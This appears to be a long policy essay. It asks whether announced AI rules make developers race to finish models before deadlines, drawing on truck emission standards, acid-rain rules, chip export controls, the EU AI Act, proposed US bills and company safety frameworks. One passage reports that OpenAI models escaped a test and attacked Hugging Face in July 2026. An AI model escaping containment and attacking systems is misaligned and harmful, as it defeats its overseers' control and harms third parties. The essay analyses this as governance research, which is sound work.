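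In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set new limits for diesel truck engines starting with model year 2007, cutting permitted soot and nitrogen oxide emissions by about 90%. Trucks with older engines were exempt. The agency expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts and manufacturers expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000.

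Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, compared monthly US sales of heavy trucks from 1991 to 2015 with the sales predicted from oil prices, economic output, the year and the season. They estimated that firms bought about 4,450 extra trucks a month in the seven months before the standards and about 5,200 fewer a month in the seven months after. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month, so firms brought forward roughly two months' worth of purchases. The published version (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins 2018) puts the total at 31,164 extra trucks and estimates that they would do as much as $118 million of environmental damage over their lifetimes.

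In their model, the rush limits itself because each truck bought early adds to the supply of freight transport and lowers what truckers can charge. Firms therefore buy early only until they expect no further gain from it. An AI race may lack this limit, since a rival's exempt model can put a developer that delays at a greater disadvantage.

The total of 31,164 depends heavily on the choice of a seven-month window. The estimate is 2,248 extra trucks a month with a five-month window and 7,376 with a six-month window, so the total could be anywhere from about 11,000 to 44,000. Oil prices also rose by 66% in 2007, which makes the effect of the standards harder to isolate.

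The start date is also doubtful. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins put it in July 2007, but a model year normally begins by 1 January of the year it is named after. If the standards began in January, most of the seven months of "early" buying came after they took effect. Some of those sales may have been trucks with engines built before the change, but the estimate would no longer strictly measure buying before the standards began.

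Others dispute that the standards caused a rush. ERM (2022), a consultancy, used cars and light trucks as a comparison and found no effect on employment in heavy-truck manufacturing around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. But employment figures can miss a short rush, because a factory can meet it with overtime. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accepts in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* that truck sales rose strongly before 2007, but attributes this to other causes, including delayed investment. The standards probably prompted some early buying, since analysts were openly advising it, but nobody has measured it well.

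Truck buyers don't rush before every standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong surge around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010, which were cheaper to meet and mostly relied on familiar technology. However, an earlier study by Lam and Bausell, which they cite, found that production rose by about 20% in the six months before the 2002 standard. Buyers also had little reason to rush before 2014. An analyst quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking estimated that a 2014 truck cost about $6,000 more but saved 2,900 gallons of fuel a year, so a sensible fleet would wait for the new model.

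Doubt about whether a rule will survive also weakens the incentive to buy early. In March 2025 the EPA said it was reconsidering its standards for 2027, and Clean Trucking's *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025) predicted less early buying as a result. *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the government's plans were somewhat clearer and some fleets were considering a small early purchase.

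### Power plants before the Acid Rain Program

President George H. W. Bush signed the Acid Rain Program into law on 15 November 1990. Its first phase began on 1 January 1995 and covered 263 of the older, dirtier generating units, so their owners had just over four years' notice.

In theory, this notice could have made pollution worse for a while. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal later have reason to sell more now, at lower prices, and power plants may then burn more. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this effect the "green paradox". Di Maria and colleagues looked for it in records of coal deliveries to American power plants from 1986 to 1994. They compared plants in the first phase with plants in the same states that came under the programme later, many of which already faced federal limits.

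The average price of coal on the spot market, where plants buy coal for immediate delivery, was 9% lower in 1990 to 1992 than in the three years before, and the discount for high-sulfur coal grew by about 40%. The 9% figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the coal market may explain part of the drop.

Plants in the first phase did not buy more coal relative to the comparison plants, nor did they switch to dirtier coal. From 1991, the coal they bought on the spot market contained about 5 to 7% less sulfur, relative to the comparison plants, apparently because they were preparing for the cap. Plants in states that required advance approval of compliance plans reduced their sulfur further.

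The exception was first-phase plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market. They increased their purchases by about 14 to 17% relative to other first-phase plants because they could take advantage of the lower price. Most plants could not. Most coal was sold under long contracts, which lasted about ten years on average, and the big plants already ran close to full capacity almost all the time. Four years was also too short to justify expanding a plant that was nearing retirement.

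Power plants also had little to gain by acting early. A plant that burned extra coal in 1994 still came under the cap in 1995, whereas a truck bought before the deadline stayed exempt for as long as it ran. Di Maria and colleagues warn that fuel users with more time and more freedom to expand might well burn more before a future climate rule takes effect.

### What decides whether developers rush

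| Case | Notice | Spare capacity | Cost of hurrying | What early action secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 70 days | Plenty: a working site and experienced staff | Other agencies' experiments | Test results, for good |
| Trucks, 2007 | About six years | Enough to sell thousands of extra trucks | Paying for a truck some months early | A truck exempt for life |
| Power plants, 1995 | Just over four years | Little | New capacity, or a way around long contracts | Cheap coal until the cap began |
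| Frontier AI training | Whatever legislators give | Some, if chips move from customers to research | Lost sales, skipped tests, perhaps a worse model | Depends on the exemption |

Longer notice does not prevent a rush. Truck buyers had about six years and still seem to have waited until the last months, because buying earlier than necessary costs money. A rush does require enough notice to finish something, and 70 days was enough in 1958 because the nuclear devices and the test site were nearly ready. A large AI training run takes months, so with 70 days' notice developers could do little more than finish the runs already under way, mainly by cutting testing short, while a year's notice would let them plan a run around the deadline.

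AI developers probably resemble the power plants in how much spare capacity they have. They have strong reasons to keep their chips busy, and they have to arrange chips and data centres long in advance. But they can take chips away from customers for a few months, which makes them more like the plants that could buy freely on the spot market.

The exemption could make developers hurry, as truck buyers did. They would have a strong incentive to do so if a model stayed exempt for life and they could go on improving it. Extra time to comply, which the EU's AI law gives to older models, is a weaker incentive. Developers also learn things from a training run, as countries do from a nuclear test, and no later rule can take that knowledge away, so they would have some incentive to hurry even without an exemption.

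Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by removing the sudden change at the deadline. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in new standards or giving credit for early compliance. For AI, if reviews lasted one month in the first year and six months by the third, developers would gain much less by finishing a few weeks before the rule took effect.

AI differs from all three cases in what happens after the rush. Firms that buy trucks early need fewer later, so the slump cancels out the surge. An AI model finished early can help build the next one, so there may be no slump.

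Suppose a government declares that developers have reached a milestone and that a six-month review will apply to every model finished more than three months later. Developers then rush to finish models before the deadline, and this rush falls within the lead time. If they work 50% faster for those three months, they take six weeks off a twelve-month lead time, as in the earlier invented example. If they need even one more model after the deadline, the six-month review adds more time than the rush removed. The rule shortens the lead time only if the exempt model is good enough for its developer to reach the acceleration without another model.

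## Two announced dates in AI: the EU's August 2025 cut-off and US chip export controls

The European Union gave AI developers a year's notice of its August 2025 cut-off and allowed two extra years to comply for any model released before that date. Developers don't seem to have hurried to release models in time. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China several times since 2022, mostly with little or no notice. Chinese companies that saw new rules coming ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips, but deliveries rose much less than orders.

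### The European cut-off

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and its competitors, began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), a developer that had placed such a model on the European market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. A model released on or after that date had to comply at once, so releasing a model one day earlier could give its developer two more years to meet the rules.

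Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would perform that many in about a month. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the class.

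Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, lists the heavier duties: developers must test their models against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware from intruders, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in the summer of 2026, did not change these duties.

The value of the extra time depends on what counts as a new model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training on a huge body of data, and any later changes by the developer count as part of the same model. A developer could therefore release a model in July 2025 and keep improving it for two years without losing the extra time. Another company that modifies the model takes on its own duties only if the modification uses more than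 about a third of the original computation.

### No visible rush

If developers wanted those two years, releases should have bunched up in June and July 2025 and thinned out afterwards. The main releases by four American companies in the four months on either side of the cut-off were:

| Date in 2025 | Release |
|---|---|
| 14 April | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| 16 April | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| 22 May | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
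| 17 June | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after a preview in March |
| 9 July | xAI's Grok 4 |
| 2 August | The EU's duties begin |
| 5 August | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| 29 September | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 12 November | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 November | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 |

Grok 4 was the only new flagship model released in the six weeks before the cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, five days after the cut-off. If OpenAI had cared about the extra time, it would surely have released the model before then. Google released Deep Think on 1 August, the last possible day, but this was a slower and more thorough mode of Gemini 2.5, which was already on sale.

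The release dates are weaker evidence against a rush than they look. Under the Commission's guidelines, an update such as Claude Opus 4.1 may count as the same model as its predecessor, in which case Anthropic had no deadline to meet. The same could be true of GPT-5, since OpenAI hasn't published which pre-training run it came from. Release dates are also so irregular that a rush of a week or two wouldn't show, though they do rule out anything like the nuclear laboratories' rush of 1958.

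None of these companies appears to have said publicly that it timed a launch around the cut-off. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for the cut-off to be delayed by two years, but the Commission refused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google meanwhile agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which details how to meet the duties, while Meta refused.

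One reason for developers not to hurry was that compliance hardly delays a release. The large companies already tested their models for dangerous abilities and published safety policies, so the law mostly required them to document and extend what they were doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among regulators on rules of this kind, which centre on writing and publishing safety frameworks.

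The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began, so it could not impose a fine in the months when a rush would have made sense. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on LessWrong, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, compared with $1 million in California and $1 million to $3 million in New York. The EU's limit is the higher of its two figures.

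Competition probably influenced release dates more than the law did. These companies were releasing a major model every few months and already had strong reason to release each one as soon as it was ready. An unfinished model released in July to beat the deadline would have been compared with its rivals in August.

The cut-off also has little effect on the research that determines lead time. The AI Act applies when a developer places a model on the market, and its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A company could probably use a new model to automate its own research for months before any duty applied. Even a real rush to release models before the cut-off would have changed when European customers got them more than when researchers did.

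### Chips that stayed just under the line

Chip controls restrict the supply of computing power rather than the release of models. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, with immediate effect. Nvidia said about $400 million of sales in that quarter were at risk. In October the Commerce Department published the general rule, which covered chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 scores about 5,000 and the H100 about 15,800.

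The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only the connection. It was selling such a chip by November, less than three months after the letter. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and extended the controls to most chips scoring 2,400 or more, and to chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they pack enough performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed a large chip that scores 2,368.

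| Chip for China | On sale from | How it stayed under the line | What the buyer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 | Connection cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | Little, except in very large clusters |
| H800 | Spring 2023 | Connection cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | Little, except in very large clusters |
| H20 | 2024 | Processing score of 2,368, on a large chip | About 85% of the H100's processing speed |

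These chips mattered more than any stockpile from before the first controls. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The 2022 letter came as a surprise, so companies had little time to rush orders, though some already held banned chips. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s for its own research.

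The H20 also shows that a threshold's effect depends on what it measures. The chip is poor for training large models but good for running them, because it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100. A limit on processing speed alone covered less of what developers needed as they came to rely more on models that reason at length before answering, and on training methods that require a lot of that output.

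### How large the stockpiling was

By the summer of 2023 Chinese companies expected tighter rules, since American newspapers had reported in June that the US government was considering them. In August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024.

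At 40% of their top speed, the 100,000 A800s could carry out a training run of about 10^26 FLOP in three months, ten times the EU's threshold. But the US rule of October 2023 came before the 2024 deliveries. Its controls were due to start 30 days after publication, but the US government applied them to Nvidia's main chips after six days. The Wall Street Journal then reported that up to $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024 might be cancelled.

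Nvidia's quarterly accounts allow a check on how much arrived early. They count China and Hong Kong together and include products other than AI chips:

| Quarter | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2023 | $1.6 billion | 22% |
| May to July 2023 | $2.7 billion | 20% |
| August to October 2023 | $4.0 billion | 22% |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | $1.9 billion | 9% |
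| November 2024 to January 2025 | $5.5 billion | 14% |
| February to April 2025 | $5.5 billion | 13% |
| May to July 2025 | $2.8 billion | 6% |

Nvidia's accounts don't clearly show that fear of the 2023 rule brought many extra chips into China. Sales to China more than doubled in the six months before the rule and halved afterwards, a surge and slump like the truck buyers'. But before the rule, Nvidia's sales to everyone else were growing equally fast, because ChatGPT had increased demand for its chips worldwide. China's share of sales stayed at a little over a fifth until then. Perhaps it would have fallen without stockpiling, as American companies outbid Chinese ones.

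The next wave of orders was bigger. According to The Information, Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is 1.1 to 1.3 million chips, with the processing power of 160,000 to 200,000 H100s. The companies feared a ban, and the success of DeepSeek's models that winter had made many Chinese companies want chips to run those models.

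In April the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, again with immediate effect. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Its total revenue from China was the same as in the quarter before, but $1.2 billion above the previous year's average of about $4.3 billion a quarter. Measured against that average, the extra deliveries had the processing power of 12,000 to 15,000 H100s. At the time, a single xAI site in Memphis had around 200,000 advanced chips.

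That estimate is rough and could be too low. Sales to China had been climbing throughout 2024, and some of the increase may have been stockpiling. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were also stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, ahead of a rule the United States published that December. Chips smuggled into China or rented abroad don't appear under China in Nvidia's accounts.

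American policy then reversed. In the summer of 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 again, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose processing score is more than six times the H20's. The Commerce Department wrote this into its rules in January 2026. A buyer who expects such permission to be withdrawn has good reason to order quickly, but by then the Chinese government was pressing companies to use domestic chips and discouraging them from buying Nvidia's.

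At the end of 2026, the argument in Washington was about chips smuggled into China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December at which members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Smuggling lets buyers get chips after a deadline, which makes it less urgent to buy them before.

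### Why chip buyers hurried and model developers did not

A chip bought before the export-control deadline keeps working for years, and the US cannot easily take it back with a later rule. Buyers who missed the deadline had no legal way to get that chip. Developers who released a model in Europe before August 2025 only postponed duties they could meet at fairly low cost.

Hurrying was also easy for the chip buyers. They wanted the chips anyway, and Nvidia was already making them in volume. Buying early had few downsides beyond tying up their money for a few months and the risk that a better chip would come out. A developer that hurries a model, by contrast, has to find more computing power or skip some of the work.

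Repeated US restrictions also contributed to the rush. After the 2022 letter and the 2023 rule, Chinese companies could assume that whatever they were still allowed to buy might soon be banned, and they placed their largest orders without an official date to aim for. The EU announced its date a year ahead and kept to it, but no visible rush followed. A long official notice period is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a rush.

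Supply limited the chip rush. Nvidia could not make chips fast enough to fill $16 billion of orders in three months, and the American government cut off sales before the company could catch up. For anyone designing a rule, the most useful finding in the chip case is that a government can limit a rush by stopping sales before supply meets demand. Legislatures can rarely do this, because they debate a law in public for months before it takes effect.

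### The American bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed three bills on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in when their duties begin and in whether they cover models that a company uses only internally. These differences largely determine whether a developer would gain by finishing a model early.

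The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its three sponsors promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that the regulator could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

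The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem. AI Futures Project also uses 18 months as an illustrative figure for the time from full automation of coding to AI that beats the top experts. On that timeline, if Congress passed the law on the day a company fully automated its coding, those measures would begin just as the company's AI surpassed the top experts.

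The limit on growth could also encourage a rush, depending on its baseline. Suppose the regulator lets each developer improve by a fixed amount a month from the level it has reached when the limit takes effect. Developers would then keep everything they gained in the 18 months before, so those that hurried most would start from the highest level. As with quotas based on past use, the regulator could avoid this by using each developer's level before the bill was published as the baseline. If the regulator instead capped capability at the same level for everyone, developers would not gain a higher limit by hurrying, though they might still try to pass the cap before it applied.

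Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations rather than the government would do the checking. A licence can delay a release for months, so a developer with a nearly finished model would have more reason to hurry than it had in Europe. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice. If developers already wait for approval, they have less to gain by releasing a model before the law takes effect. A licence required only for release would also not stop a company from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

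The FRONTIER Act has moved furthest through Congress. It was introduced on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the discussion draft it grew out of, according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since produced a revised version that no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version sets out its coverage in detail, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains how it would work.

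That version sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California's law, SB 53, uses the same threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models were thought to exceed 10^26 operations in October 2025. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and the FRONTIER Act would count any "substantial modification", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting its training in two. It could still stay just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips within three months.

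The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company that "has trained, or initiated training of" a model above the threshold. Developers would therefore gain no general exemption by finishing training before the law passes, which is a clear improvement on the European approach. Early release would still offer a smaller advantage. Developers would have to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks when they deploy it or a substantially modified version, so a model deployed before the law took effect and changed only slightly afterwards might never need one. The regulator would have 180 days to define a substantial modification, and a definition that exempted larger changes would make early release more attractive.

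A company comes under the heavier duties if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months and has revenue above $50 million. The strictest duties apply above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Because the test covers three years of spending, a company can't escape by cutting its budget just before the law begins. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, and any change would need at least 180 days' notice, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. Notice of a higher threshold gives companies no reason to rush, because a company that expects to drop out of the rules would rather wait.

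The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. One order of each kind could halt a developer for about four and a half months, which would lengthen the lead time only if no other developer were close behind.

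| Bill | When its main duties would begin | Models used only internally | Incentive to finish early |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | After 18 months; emergency orders almost at once | Tested before use | Possibly strong, if limits on growth start from the level reached by then |
| MONITOR Act | When licensing starts | The licence applies to release | Moderate for models close to release |
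| FRONTIER Act, July version | Key rules due within 180 days | Risk reports from large developers; emergency orders | Weak: covers past training, but not all reports on older models |

For now, the chance that any of these bills becomes law in its present form is too small to justify an expensive rush. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then have to start again. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the others have no current Republican co-leader. But developers now know roughly what a federal law might contain, just as Chinese chip buyers knew roughly what new export controls might contain in the summer of 2023. The notice period in a final bill would add to that early warning.

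The executive branch can act faster. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the White House SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Four weeks is too short to train a new model, and finishing one early would not exempt a company from the audit.

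## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Until Congress passes one of these bills, the most detailed American rules on automating AI research are those that AI companies have written for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous levels of AI ability and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. All three include thresholds for AI research automation. Only OpenAI promises to halt development at that point, and it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them.

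### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress reaches twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress. A doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen also counts.

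Doubling the pace is a large step by this definition. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power over a year and better methods get three times as much out of it, for ninefold growth. At twice the pace, one year would bring two years' worth of that growth, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve that, since they would still have to wait for chips.

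OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, sets two thresholds for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or several months in which a generation of model progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for example if a step like the one from o1 to o3 took four weeks. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May.

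Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for machine-learning research. Earlier versions set two such levels. Google's models would reach one if they had substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past, and the other if they could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Most of these thresholds come late. Replacing a company's whole research staff is close to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI reaches that milestone almost a third of the way from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, so a government that relied on these thresholds would lose almost a third of its warning time. OpenAI's High level should come much earlier, and OpenAI says that by then it must have made real progress on the precautions it will need at the Critical level.

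### What each company promises

| Company and version | Promise when AI research reaches the top threshold | What can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, public risk reports | Promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | A rival's comparable system with weaker safeguards |
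| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Secure the model's weights; reduce the risk before external or high-risk internal use | Security may be adequate if it matches that of similar models |

Google DeepMind requires its deployment precautions only for external use and high-risk internal use, "not further development", so it could keep training a successor model while it worked on those precautions. Google decides whether using a model to automate its own research counts as high-risk.

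OpenAI's promise is the strongest on paper, and the company has already had to apply a Critical threshold once, in cybersecurity, where the framework also requires a halt. In July 2026, when OpenAI was treating its newest model as High, its models escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that Critical might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

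OpenAI later announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On 3 September, 40 days after the Fortune article, it released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted copies of the model, monitored all of the model's tool use and required an alignment test before staff could use it. The company also paused any work that did not meet the new safeguards until that work complied.

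These are real precautions, and OpenAI could fairly reply that its framework requires a halt only until it has specified safeguards. But if the self-improvement threshold works the same way, crossing it would add weeks rather than months to the lead time.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, went further than any of these. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk.

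On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) introduced a complete rewrite of the policy that dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research.

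Anthropic's main reason was what it calls a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found its old lists of required safeguards too rigid for abilities that nobody had yet seen.

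Anthropic rewrote its rules just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, and the timing looks bad. But a complete rewrite surely takes longer than two weeks, so the February finding can't have prompted it. Anthropic also kept some of the old duty in another form. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required it to explain how it was limiting the risk from models with harmful goals of their own, and it now discusses that risk in regular public reports whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

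Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer whose model reaches the AI research threshold should be able to make a strong case that even a top state's hackers could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

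It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can make a convincing case for safety, it will delay for as long as it takes to match them. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

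### How the months disappear

Suppose a company's AI really crosses its threshold twelve months before the acceleration. Several things can happen before the crossing has any effect.

Before acting on a threshold, a company has to agree that it has been crossed, and the criteria leave a lot of room for argument. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI never explains what separates a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. According to the post, outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that document, finds that Google also relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. If staff spend two months arguing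 over whether a threshold has been crossed, a twelve-month lead shrinks to ten months.

Companies have a decent reason to keep their thresholds vague. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms and the best tests change often. But judging each model on all the evidence instead makes it easier for a company to reach the conclusion it prefers.

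Waiting for evidence also takes time. OpenAI calls its test, a fivefold pace of progress that lasts "several months", a "lagging indicator". If "several months" means three, the company would make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the test. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, the fivefold pace begins with the superhuman coder, so the test would confirm the acceleration at about the time AI matched the best human researchers. OpenAI could act earlier on its other indicator, the superhuman research scientist, if its leaders agreed that they had one. In the invented case, waiting three months for data would leave seven months.

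The public may not find out until the model is released, and by then the company may have used it internally for months. Google DeepMind assesses a new model against its critical levels before the first external release, and the card for Gemini 3 Pro on its *Model cards* page is dated the day the model launched. Anthropic has a better rule. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has already analysed. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. In the example, the delay in informing the public leaves six months.

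#### Moving the line

A company can also change the threshold as its models get close. Anthropic keeps an unusually complete public record of its changes:

| Date | Anthropic's AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
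| February 2026 | Rewrites the policy; acceleration now means two years of progress in one |
| April 2026 | Specifies that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing |

The April and July changes both reduced the number of situations that count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic called the April revision mostly a clarification, prompted by readers who had found the wording ambiguous. In July it said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

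The July change matters most for lead time. Suppose new ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have slowed by half, but AI doubles it, so overall progress continues at its old speed. Anthropic argues that this is no sign of a coming acceleration, because the two effects may go on cancelling out. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but half of such a company's progress would already come from AI. If the obstacle then eased, perhaps because a large new data centre opened, progress could accelerate with little further warning. Anthropic's other test, whether AI could replace its entire research staff, might still detect this case.

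OpenAI has said that it will probably change its thresholds. In April 2025, it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which models are supposed to trigger before they reach a critical level. If a model triggers one but still seems far from the critical level, Google may reset the alert. It may also tighten its alerts if progress speeds up.

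All of this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. People who define a threshold years in advance will get some of it wrong, and it would be silly to forbid them from fixing it. The problem is that the company making the correction is also the one that would have to slow down. If a revision shortens the lead time of the company in the example by another two months, four months remain.

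#### Looking at rivals

Even after a company declares that it has crossed a threshold, its rivals' actions may free it from its commitments. Under a clause OpenAI introduced in April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

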